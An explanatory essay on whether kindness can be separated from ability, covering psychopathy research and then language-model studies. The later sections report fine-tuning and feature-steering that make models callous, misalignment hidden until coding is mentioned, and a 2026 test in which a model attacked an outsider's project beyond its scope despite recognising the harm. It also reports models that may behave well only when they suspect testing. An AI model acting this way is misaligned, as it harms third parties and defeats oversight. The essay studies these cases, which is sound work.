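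Two other studies found less selective behaviour. In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, people who were more callous offered strangers less money, even when the stranger could punish a low offer, and tended to offer less to a friend too. Those games were imaginary, which may explain the difference. However, *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* used real rewards and found that Greek prisoners with more psychopathic traits cooperated and returned favours less often. People with mild traits and good self-control may typically cheat selectively, while those who end up in prison may be more generally selfish.

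If Gervais and colleagues are right, behaviour is a poor way to count people who lack kindness. Someone who treats valuable friends well and cheats only people they will never see again may seem kind to almost everyone who knows them without being kind in the sense used here.

### Why hasn't sociopathy taken over?

If callousness can be an advantage, it is reasonable to ask why most people aren't callous. Some writers see the answer as a reason for optimism about AI. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, describes their argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) but rejects their conclusion. The optimists point out that sociopathy hasn't spread to the whole population. They argue that humans are good at spotting people who want to make deals with them but don't care about them, and that those people do worse. On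 this view, really caring about others in a way they can verify is useful, and other minds that have to get on with each other might learn to care too.

The optimists are right that callousness can't have had a large, steady advantage in most human societies, or it would have become far more common. This shows that selection can favour kindness without anyone designing it. But kindness isn't universal either. In Mealey's model, neither the callous type nor the kind type ever takes over, because each does better when it is rare enough. The mutation account supports the optimists more, because it implies that selection has always worked against callousness but hasn't eliminated it.

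The claim that people can spot cheats is also doubtful, at least for first meetings. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* used the same conversations as Gervais and colleagues and had observers guess who had gone on to keep the money. Their guesses were inaccurate, and they didn't agree with each other. People may still identify cheats over months of dealing with them, or hear about them from others. If so, reputation would do more than a talent for reading character to keep callousness rare, and would be the main reason it stays rare.

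Soares replies that kindness was only one way to get the benefits it brought our ancestors. It helped them form alliances and win trust, and so have more children, but a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others could easily inspect, might have done the same. In the game above, for example, a population of selfish people who always kept their promises would do just as well as a population of kind ones. Most humans seem to care about each other, so kindness was evidently a practical solution for brains like ours, but this doesn't show that it was the only one.

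The optimists' argument also depends on cheats being easy enough to catch and weak enough to punish. In the game, *k* is how quickly the penalty for cheating rises as cheats become more common. With *c* = 1, lowering *k* from 50 to 5 raises the stable share of cheats from 2% to 20%. If *k* falls below 1, cheats do better than cooperators even when almost everyone cheats, and cooperation dies out.

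## Can upbringing or treatment supply kindness that is missing?

If harsh surroundings make some people callous, better surroundings should make fewer people callous, and treatment might help those who already are. But parents and therapists can respond only to the behavior they see. A child who is punished for hitting and praised for sharing may behave well without caring more about anyone. Better behavior alone therefore does not show that an upbringing or a treatment has produced kindness.

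### Does good care make children less callous?

Callous children tend to have less warm parents, but this may be because such children are hard to be warm to, or because parents and children share genes. Hyde's adoption study avoided the problem of shared genes, and in 2018 Rebecca Waller and colleagues avoided it in another way, by comparing 227 pairs of identical twins. The twin whose parents treated them more harshly and less warmly tended to be more callous. Genes can't explain that difference, but parents may have lost patience with the more difficult twin.

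An experiment that changes children's care can test whether care affects callousness. Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania filled its orphanages with children who got little individual attention, and many institutions still worked this way a decade after his fall. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned half of 136 young children living in institutions to foster families. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that, at about 12, children who had lived in institutions had more callous-unemotional traits than children who never had. Foster care reduced these traits in boys but not in girls. The benefit seemed to depend on how carers responded when the boys were upset, rather than on the carers' general warmth.

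This is some of the best evidence that care affects callousness, because the researchers assigned children to foster care at random. But there is no obvious reason why foster care should help only boys, and a result that appears in only half of a small sample may be due to chance.

By contrast, Robert Kumsta and colleagues (2012) found no significant rise in callous-unemotional traits among teenagers whom British families had adopted from Romania after severe early deprivation. Good adoptive homes may have undone the harm. Many of the children who had spent more than six months in institutions had low IQs when young, which mostly recovered by adulthood. Deprivation bad enough to lower a child's IQ for years evidently doesn't always make the child callous. This is modest evidence that kindness and intelligence depend on somewhat different things in early life.

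### Does parent training change callous children or only their conduct?

*Treatment of childhood disruptive behavior disorders and callous-unemotional traits* (Perlstein, Fair and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 studies with 9,405 participants, whose average age was ten. Treatment improved the conduct of callous children by 1.08 standard deviations and that of other disruptive children by 1.01. The callous children behaved worse at the start and still behaved worse at the end, by 0.73 standard deviations. Their callous-unemotional traits hardly changed, with an average effect of 0.09 (margin of error from −0.02 to 0.20).

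The two results aren't comparable, so they aren't clear evidence that treatment changes conduct and leaves concern alone. The figures for conduct measure change between the start and end of treatment. Families tend to seek help when a child is at their worst, so some of that improvement would have happened anyway. The result for callous traits comes from studies that compared treated children with a control group, as Perlstein explains in a podcast by ACAMH, a British child mental health charity. Such comparisons exclude improvement that would have happened without treatment, so the true gap between the two effects is probably smaller than it looks.

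Treatments that trained parents reduced callous traits by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect that would move an average child in these studies to about the 42nd percentile for callousness. The better-designed studies, across all types of treatment, found an average reduction of 0.26. This is encouraging because a spurious effect would usually shrink as methods improve. Studies in which parents rated the traits also found a reduction (0.16), but parents who have spent months on a programme have a motive to see progress.

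Some individual trials report much larger changes. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* describes a randomised trial of parent training at home with 66 families, in which psychopathy scores in the trained group fell by 0.95 standard deviations and stayed low for 20 months. This is again a before-and-after change, so it doesn't contradict the pooled estimate. Further analysis linked falls in callous traits to mothers becoming less harsh and more consistent, which suggests that the training worked as its designers intended.

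*Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary parent training often fails to bring callous children's conduct into the normal range. Eva Kimonis, one of Fleming's co-authors, therefore adapted parent–child interaction therapy, in which a therapist watches a parent and child play and coaches the parent during the session. The adapted version trains parents to be warmer, relies more on reward than punishment, and teaches children to notice and respond to other people's feelings. Kimonis and colleagues reported that callous traits fell and empathy rose in a 2019 pilot with 23 families, but the pilot had no control group.

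A later study of children aged 3 to 7, *Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits*, found that callous traits improved with this therapy but affective empathy did not. Anxious callous children improved faster on some measures of conduct, but less anxious ones, who are thought to be closer to adult psychopathy, kept their gains better.

One explanation for callousness falling while affective empathy stays the same is that questionnaires on callous traits partly measure behaviour. The widely used Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, for example, includes whether a child apologises to people they have hurt. Parents can teach a child to say sorry, and this will lower the score whether or not the child feels sorry. Alternatively, the researchers may have missed a real improvement in empathy, because it is hard to tell what a five-year-old feels.

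Older children can describe their own feelings, but their answers may be biased. *Impact VR* tested a programme that uses virtual reality to teach social and emotional skills to young people with conduct disorder. Three months after the programme ended, participants rated themselves 0.70 standard deviations less callous than the control group did, although the groups had not differed significantly straight after it. New skills may take time to affect how people see themselves, but participants also knew what the programme was trying to teach them and might have answered accordingly. *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits* notes that most earlier research was on children under 12, and that the few studies of adolescents often had weak designs.

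### What happened at Oak Ridge?

Treatment for adults has a much worse reputation, largely because of one study. In the 1960s the psychiatrist Elliott Barker set up a therapeutic community at Oak Ridge, a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. Patients ran most of their own treatment, which took about 80 hours a week and was meant to develop empathy and a sense of responsibility for each other.

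Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme with 146 untreated men, nearly all of whom had been in prison instead. They matched the men on age, criminal history and most recent offence, scored psychopathy from their files, and followed them for an average of about ten years. Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, give the share who reoffended:

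| Group | Any offence, untreated | Any offence, treated | Violent offence, untreated | Violent offence, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without psychopathy | 58% | 44% | 39% | 22% |
| With psychopathy | 90% | 87% | 55% | 77% |

The Oak Ridge programme seemed to make most men less violent but men with psychopathy more violent. Rice and colleagues, quoted in Larsen's *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research* (2019), suggested that empathy training might have taught the men with psychopathy how to "facilitate the manipulation and exploitation of others". On this view, all the men learned more about other people's feelings, but only some cared about them. If so, the training improved cognitive empathy without adding kindness, and did harm as a result. But the study measured only reoffending, so it couldn't show whether the men had become more manipulative.

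The programme's methods suggest other explanations for its failure to teach kindness. Patients couldn't refuse to take part. Staff gave some of them LSD, alcohol and other drugs to break down their defences, and kept groups naked for up to two weeks in a sealed room, where they drank liquid food through tubes in the wall. According to Science News' *Rehab for psychopaths*, men who adapted well sat on committees that punished the others. One former patient, Jim Motherall, said he left in 1976 full of hatred for the staff and unable to control his anger. Larsen reports that a Canadian judge compared the treatment to torture in 2017.

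This alone doesn't explain why men without psychopathy did better than their untreated counterparts. But Skeem and colleagues note that patients with psychopathy went to a disciplinary programme and to seclusion more often than other patients, and that this kind of punishment predicted later offending. The punishment may have made them more violent, or the most dangerous men may have both broken more rules in the hospital and committed more crimes later.

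Rice and colleagues also didn't assign the men at random, so the treated and untreated men could have differed in ways that matching missed. A difference that affected all the treated men equally couldn't explain why the results for men with and without psychopathy moved in opposite directions, but a difference confined to men with psychopathy could. Only 92 of the men had psychopathy, and half of them were treated. The gap of 22 percentage points between the treated and untreated halves amounts to about ten people, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3 to 41 points. The programme may well have harmed men with psychopathy, but the study gives a poor estimate of how much.

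### Have other programmes made callous people worse?

A 2000 study by Robert Hare and colleagues seemed to support the idea that callous people exploit what they learn. It covered 278 men in English prisons, some of whom took short courses in anger management and social skills. Among men high in factor 1, which measures callous and manipulative traits, 86% of those who took the courses reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of those who didn't. But Skeem and colleagues point out that men high in factor 1 also reoffended more if they took educational or vocational courses, which are unlikely to teach manipulation. Perhaps the men who signed up for any course already differed from those who didn't.

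The other study came from a Canadian programme for sex offenders. In 1999 Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree found that, among men with higher psychopathy scores, those who behaved well in treatment were more likely to commit serious offences afterwards. It looked as though they had fooled their therapists. Olver's *Treatment of psychopathic offenders* describes how later research did not support this result. When Barbaree used better records and followed the men for about five years, 34% of those who had behaved well and 30% of those who had behaved badly committed violent offences, which is no real difference. Calvin Langton and colleagues then studied a larger group from the same programme and raised the cut-off for psychopathy from 15 to 25, because many men who score 15 aren't especially psychopathic. They found that men with psychopathy who behaved badly in treatment committed new sexual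 offences at about twice the rate of the others.

Other results are moderately hopeful. Skeem and colleagues followed 871 psychiatric patients outside prison, 72 of them with psychopathy, and found that the patients with psychopathy were as likely as the others to become less violent after enough treatment. Stephen Wong and colleagues compared 32 men with psychopathy who had completed a Canadian violence-reduction programme with 32 similar untreated men. Similar numbers in each group were convicted again, but the treated men received a little over half as much prison time for new offences, which suggests that their crimes were less serious. None of this research assigned people to treatment at random, and men who finish a programme may be more motivated than those who don't. Still, these results make Oak Ridge look like an exception.

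### Do these programmes produce concern for others?

Most of the better treatment programmes don't try to supply kindness. In Wong's model, therapists manage callousness and manipulation as obstacles, and work on problems that lead to crime, such as drug use, poor control of anger and beliefs that excuse violence. Olver defends this approach by arguing that factor 1 traits stay stable with age, predict violence less well than factor 2 traits, and are unlikely to respond to treatment. He argues that attempts to make men with psychopathy warm and empathic will probably fail, and that there is little evidence such attempts reduce crime.

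Treatment that mainly targets conduct is sensible for public safety, but a fall in violence is then weak evidence that anyone has become kinder. In a study of 152 men in the same violence-reduction programme, those with the most pronounced callous traits made the least progress, even though the programme mainly targeted conduct.

Older studies did report changes in patients' feelings. In 2002 Randall Salekin reviewed 42 of them and found that about 62% of patients benefited from treatment, compared with 20% of people who received none. Some studies counted greater empathy or capacity for guilt as success. But many described a single patient, most lacked a control group, and only four used the PCL-R. Therapists who believe that a patient has developed a conscience may be right, but they are not impartial.

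Treatment could instead target attention. If people with psychopathy overlook others' distress because they are fixed on a goal, as Newman proposes, practice at noticing other things might help. Arielle Baskin-Sommers, John Curtin and Newman tested such training in 2015. Offenders with psychopathy improved on the tasks they practised and on others they hadn't, which is evidence that a habit of paying attention can be learned. People with psychopathy can respond more normally to others' pain when an experimenter tells them to imagine it, so such a habit might help them do this without prompting. However, improvement on laboratory tasks doesn't show that they care more about strangers, and closer attention could equally help them spot a victim's weaknesses.

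### Do people with psychopathic traits pretend to be good?

Deceit is a defining trait of psychopathy, so many clinicians assume that psychopathic people will lie on any questionnaire to look good. Ray, Hall and colleagues tested this in *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* (2013) by pooling 45 studies. Participants filled in a psychopathy questionnaire and a scale designed to catch people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous. Those with more psychopathic traits scored slightly lower on this scale (r = −.11). The correlation was zero for the factor closest to callousness and charm, but the questionnaires most often measured this factor as boldness, so the result is less informative about callousness than it sounds.

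Psychopathic traits correlated more strongly (.27) with faking bad, which means claiming strange and unlikely problems. This correlation came almost entirely from the impulsive, antisocial traits (.32) and may partly reflect careless answers.

The negative correlation between psychopathy scores and faking good is partly built into the method. Suppose a callous man wants to make a good impression. He denies using people, which lowers his psychopathy score, and claims never to have told a lie, which raises his score for faking. He then appears in the data as a man with few psychopathic traits who fakes a lot. The better he hides his traits, the more he strengthens the negative correlation, and with it the apparent evidence that psychopathic people don't hide them. Scales for faking good also give high scores to some honest people, since a few really are as conscientious as they say.

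But Ray and colleagues also cite a study by Joshua Miller and colleagues that avoids some of these problems. It compared people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by people who know them, and found considerable agreement. Many people with psychopathic traits seem willing to admit to them, perhaps because they see little to be ashamed of.

The participants in Ray's studies mostly answered in confidence and had nothing to gain by lying. A prisoner before a parole board has a lot to gain, and so does a patient whose therapist will write a report. The same person can answer a researcher frankly and lie to a parole board, because each suits them at the time. Callous people may therefore be harder to identify when the answer matters to them, which includes the situations where others most need to know.

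Progress in treatment can still predict better behaviour later. In one of the Canadian programmes for sex offenders, men with psychopathy who made more progress on the problems linked to their crimes committed fewer violent offences after release (r = −.40). Parole boards need such predictions, but they don't reveal motives. A man may stay out of trouble because he has come to care about his victims or because he has learned that violence ruins his own life.

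To tell them apart, researchers would have to give people a chance to help others when helping takes effort and brings them no reward. The handle-squeezing task that Lockwood and colleagues gave to patients with brain damage would be a reasonable choice, if participants did it before and after treatment. The task would work only if participants believed that their therapist and the parole board would never see the results.

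## Can kindness and ability be separated in language models?

Researchers can try removing a language model's kindness to see whether its intelligence remains, an experiment that would be unethical on a person. They can alter a copy, compare it with the original and repeat the same test as often as they like.

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. This "pre-training" gives the model most of its knowledge and lets it write in the voice of almost anyone, kind or cruel. Developers then "fine-tune" it, by training it on a smaller set of examples or by rewarding answers they prefer, so that it responds as a helpful and harmless assistant.

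Kindness in people depends on motive, and nobody has a reliable way to check what motives a language model has, if any. For models, "kindness" here means only behaviour that usually goes with it, such as refusing to hurt someone for gain. To show that this behaviour is separable from ability, researchers need to measure the behaviour and the ability before and after changing a model, but most have measured only the behaviour.

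### Can a personality questionnaire make a model callous?

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first tested 318 adults online, 277 of whom completed every task. People higher in psychopathy reported less sympathy for others and more enjoyment of their suffering. Self-rated cognitive empathy didn't help predict how psychopathic someone was.

Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure the dark triad. Each training example paired a questionnaire statement with the darkest possible answer, such as "I strongly agree". The training sets were tiny, with 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism, up to 64 for psychopathy and about 140 in a combined set. The researchers also trained models to give the opposite answers, which made 56 fine-tuned models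 in all.

They tested the models on a dark triad questionnaire that shared no statements with the training data, an empathy questionnaire, 20 moral dilemmas and six choices about whether to lie. Models trained on the psychopathy statements scored 3.58 out of 5 for psychopathy, compared with 2.16 for the original models. These models endorsed harm in 50% of the dilemmas where even a utilitarian would think it did too little good, up from 22%. They also lied slightly more often to gain at someone else's expense. Their cognitive empathy scores stayed about the same (3.84, compared with 3.62).

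This resembles the popular picture of psychopathy, in which people understand others but don't care about them. But the empathy scores are based on the models' self-reports of how well they read people. Such questionnaires measure ability poorly in humans, and there is no obvious reason to trust them more in models.

Lulla and colleagues report no test of general ability before and after fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the fine-tuned models had limited general use and followed instructions poorly, because they had learned to give very short answers. The study is therefore good evidence that a little training can make a model's answers callous, but not that the model keeps its abilities.

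The resemblance to humans is also weaker than it seems. For example, Lulla and colleagues report that narcissistic people and narcissistic language models both tended to lie more and claim more cognitive empathy. But their statistical model of narcissism in people predicted new participants' scores no better than guessing the average, so the human pattern is uncertain.

### Can researchers turn up callousness inside a model?

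In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed a model's internal activity instead of retraining the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into "features", each of which tends to become active when the text involves a particular idea. Amplifying a feature while the model writes often changes its answers.

They looked for antisocial features in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. The first was to have the model answer 140 questionnaire statements once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one, then pick the three features that differed most. The second was to search the features' labels for words such as "narcissistic". The table shows how the model answered in each condition:

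| Condition | Dark traits, self-described (1–5) | Dark choices in scenarios (1–5) | Endorses harm that does little good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% |
| Features found by comparing answers, amplified | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% |
| Same features, suppressed | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% |
| Features found by label, amplified | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% |
| Instructed to be Machiavellian | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% |

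Amplifying the features found by label made the model describe itself as darker without changing its choices in the scenarios. Berg and Lulla conclude that such interventions can change what a model reports about itself without changing what it does. This is a useful warning, but the last column doesn't fit it well, because amplifying those features more than doubled the model's willingness to endorse harm in the dilemmas. Instructing the model to be Machiavellian doubled that willingness, and so did suppressing the antisocial features. Perhaps almost any interference makes this model answer the dilemmas badly, whether or not it makes the model more callous.

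The "choices" were also just the model's ratings of 12 written scenarios, after a prompt that described the task as a personality questionnaire, so they are closer to self-description than to behaviour.

When Berg and Lulla amplified the three features one at a time, the effects differed. The "manipulation and control" feature made the model more exploitative but not more aggressive. The "acting without consequences" feature made it more aggressive and more willing to endorse harm. The "disregard for societal expectations" feature mainly made the model's already harmful answers more extreme. This supports their view that antisocial tendencies in the model have separable components. They also say that the features together had a larger effect on the scenarios than the sum of their separate effects, but their own figures are 0.77 points together and 0.85 for the sum.

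Their most surprising result is that none of the features made the model more deceptive. The researchers suggest that safety training may have protected honesty better than other kinds of good conduct. But one of their two tests of deception was a game in which the model advised another player which of two options to choose. When the researchers swapped the payoffs, the model still recommended the same option, so its advice can't show whether it was trying to deceive. The remaining evidence is two of the 12 scenarios, which is too little to establish that deception is separate from exploitation.

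Berg and Lulla didn't test general ability either. The model's self-rated callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its self-rated cognitive empathy fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. But when they amplified five features instead of three, the model failed to give a usable answer to nine of the 12 scenarios. Strong interference damages ability, and nobody checked how much the weaker interference had damaged it.

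### Why does training on insecure code make a model malicious?

Models can also become antisocial after training that never mentions personality. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing insecure code as well as on the code itself.

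Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

Wang and colleagues then looked for features that had become more active in the malicious models. They call one of these the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. The model trained on insecure code also stopped giving malicious answers after further training on only 200 harmless examples.

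In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found related features in four other models, including features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. They searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that affected behaviour and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

A plausible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and fine-tuning selects one, normally a helpful assistant. Someone who gives a customer dangerous code without saying so is more likely to be a villain than a good assistant, so training on such code makes the model act more like a villain in general.

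These findings about features don't show whether the model keeps its abilities. Wang and colleagues limited their interventions so that answers stayed mostly coherent, but a model can lose a lot of ability and still give coherent answers.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) provides the before-and-after comparison that the other studies lack. The researchers fine-tuned four models on insecure code and had GPT-4o rate their answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better conduct. GPT-4.1's rating fell from 93 to 42, and the other three lost roughly 25 to 35 points. The models also answered 228 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Two scored about 2 percentage points lower than before and one scored higher, but none of the four had a statistically detectable loss of accuracy.

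This is good evidence that a model can behave much worse while keeping most of its knowledge. But a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model can still carry out a long plan, and 228 questions are too few to rule out a small loss.

Costa and Vicente also found one ability that got worse. They asked the models to answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 characters. The original GPT-4o chose the most extreme answers 19% of the time, and the version trained on insecure code did so 73% of the time. That version's answers for the same character were also less consistent. Working out how different people would answer resembles cognitive empathy, so the model may have lost some of this ability along with its good conduct. However, a version trained on secure code gave extreme answers 48% of the time, so much of the change seems to come from the retraining rather than the insecure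 code.

### Is good conduct a connected whole?

Emergent misalignment can also support nearly the opposite conclusion. Training a model to write bad code is a small change, but it affects the model's answers about money, politics and much else. If the model had learned each kind of good behaviour separately, only its code should have changed. Lulla and colleagues similarly found that training a model on statements about any one of the three dark traits raised its scores on all three. Models may have learned from human writing that people who are careless of others in one way tend to be careless in other ways. If so, models may learn kind behaviour from people as a connected whole, and it would be hard to remove one part and leave the rest.

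The connection is far from complete. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misconduct as broad but uneven across questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the altered models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites research in which training on insecure code did not produce this misconduct in one Qwen model. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not generally malicious.

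Bad conduct can also be limited to certain situations. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a model on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model seemed fine on standard tests but gave malicious answers when its instructions mentioned coding. A model's kindness to most users is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat everyone.

Kind behaviours could be closely connected to each other and still be separable from ability, just as a car's lights can all fail together because they share a fuse while the radio keeps playing. Costa and Vicente's results look rather like this, since good conduct collapsed on many subjects at once while exam scores hardly changed.

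The connected-whole reading is more relevant to whether minds lack kindness by default. A language model learns how kind people behave from the same text that gives it most of its abilities, so developers don't have to build kind behaviour from scratch. But the model also learns how cruel people behave, and a few thousand bad examples can be enough to bring out cruel behaviour. Byrnes's claim that minds lack kindness by default is about brain-like AI, which needn't learn mainly by imitating people, so the evidence from language models does little to refute it.

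### Does a model stop when it knows it would hurt someone?

In those experiments, researchers deliberately made the models behave worse, and most of the models were much less capable than the best ones of late 2026. A more recent case involves a very capable model that nobody had trained to misbehave. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The testers had given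 the model internet access and turned off its usual safeguards against hacking, so the test doesn't show how it behaves for ordinary users.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the attack.

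With more than about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But when left to carry on, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Like some people with psychopathy, the model could give the right moral answer without acting on it. An explicit rule affected its behaviour much more than information about the victim did, which is roughly what we would expect from someone who follows rules but doesn't care about others.

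Järviniemi and colleagues suspect something closer to motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was part of the simulation, which would have made the attack acceptable, and its bad arguments always favoured this conclusion. In other runs, its written reasoning didn't mention harm to real people. This resembles Newman's account of psychopathy, in which people fixed on a goal overlook everything else, more than Blair's, in which they notice distress but aren't troubled by it. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so the comparison is only suggestive.

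Most of the other models the researchers tested also continued the attack in some runs while saying, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear mismatch.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. All of these models are highly capable, yet they behaved very differently, which suggests that ability doesn't determine conduct. However, the study compared finished models and didn't measure general ability before and after a change, so it can't show that anyone removed kindness while leaving ability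 intact.

Some of the good conduct may have little to do with kindness. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm, so a more capable version might have gone ahead. Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested. They may treat outsiders better than Mythos 5 does, or they may behave well only when they think someone is checking.

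## What follows for AI training that only loosely targets kindness?

Developers reward a model for behaviour that usually goes with kindness, but they can't check its motives. Someone who worries about this could draw a pessimistic conclusion from the human evidence:

1. Our ancestors lived in groups where caring about others was useful, yet natural selection still left some people without kindness.
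2. AI training targets kindness less directly than that selection did.
3. AI training will therefore fail to produce kindness more often.

### Does the human failure rate carry over to AI?

At most about one adult in a hundred has the full combination of psychopathic traits, and most people care about somebody, so the first premise is as useful to an optimist as to a pessimist. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues, much like the optimists Soares describes, that the pressure to seem like a good ally mostly produced people who really are good allies, so similar pressure on AI will probably produce AIs that are too.

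If psychopathy is instead a strategy that succeeds when it is rare, there is no error rate to apply to AI training. This isn't very reassuring, because it suggests that a process that rewards results will produce callousness wherever callousness gets better results. The risk for AI would then depend on whether a callous model can get more reward in training than a kind one.

A bigger problem for both sides is that everyone in these statistics has a human brain. Variation among people shows how reliably human genes and families produce kindness, but it is almost no evidence about minds built in another way.

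It is also unclear that AI training targets kindness less directly than natural selection did. Selection favored kindness only because it helped people leave more descendants, whereas developers reward considerate answers on purpose. Their training is loose because a model that behaves well for some other reason earns the same reward. But selection had this problem too, since someone who faked kindness perfectly would have had as many children as a kind person.

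Byrnes replies to the commenter that evolution produced a learning system, rather than training people to be kind in the way that developers train a model. The system includes built-in rewards that lead a child to care about friends and want to fit in, and each child learns from those rewards. AI programmers normally write the rewards themselves, and don't search through thousands of alternatives for a set that produces kind agents. This is a good reason to doubt that what worked for humans will work for AI. But developers change their methods when a model behaves badly, which is a crude search of the same kind, with far fewer generations and more foresight.

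### Why does Byrnes expect ruthlessness?

Byrnes's own argument starts from what a very capable AI would have to do, such as run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences, and doesn't depend on how many people lack kindness. An AI that acted at random would never do these things, so something must explain how a capable AI finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

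The first is that the AI has goals and searches for actions that will achieve them. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, works like this, and so do planning algorithms, which compare the predicted results of different actions. Such a search will use any method that achieves the goal, including ones the programmers would hate. If they want people to be happy, a system that maximises the chance of happiness might forcibly drug people. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes thinks human brains also learn and plan this way, and that people would be ruthless too if evolution hadn't given them social drives.

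The second explanation is imitation. A model that copies people who aren't ruthless won't be ruthless by default, and Byrnes believes that language models get nearly all their abilities this way. But he doesn't expect imitation to lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years and asks whether they would invent new fields of science, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC without outside help. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that it would have to depend on results. As the models learned more from results, human text would influence them less, and they would gradually lose the kindness they had copied from it.

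One commenter disputes the claim that kindness must fade, arguing that developers could keep training a model's character as it learns, so that this training never becomes a negligible share of the total. People often interpret new experiences through values they already hold, which tends to strengthen those values, and a model might do the same. The commenter thinks this would probably produce kind AIs, but is less confident about superintelligence. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that character training instils real concern and not just a convincing show of it, and loosely targeted training can't guarantee that.

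Another commenter points out that humans pursue goals well enough to build a civilisation and yet aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, so he thinks there is probably a way to combine powerful planning with kindness. He isn't certain, because human kindness might depend on having a human body and a childhood in a human community, which programmers can't easily supply.

Byrnes also argues that a ruthless planner can copy any strategy that works. If loving parents tend to have more grandchildren, someone who cared only about having many grandchildren could act like a loving parent for as long as it helped. So training that rewards results should never favour real kindness over a perfect imitation. Byrnes thinks human evolution still produced real love because genes can't build a drive as abstract as wanting grandchildren, and because people aren't good enough at long-term planning to be very effective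 when ruthless. If he is right, kindness was useful to our ancestors partly because of their limitations, and more capable minds might not need it.

But if reward favours neither kindness nor its imitation, what the model learned before this training matters a lot. If it has already picked up kindness from human text, the training would not particularly tend to remove it. This no longer holds if the model can often earn more reward by cheating undetected, because a ruthless model would do so. The argument is therefore strongest where developers check behaviour badly.

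Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, and it turned out not to be psychopathic. He would probably also be confused if a model stayed kind after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. The models that AISI tested don't settle whether he is right, because they all learned from human text first. Mythos 5 pursued its task to an outsider's detriment, as Byrnes would expect of a ruthless planner, but the later Mythos 5.1 hardly ever did, so further development doesn't always make a model more ruthless.

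### Does understanding other people lead to caring about them?

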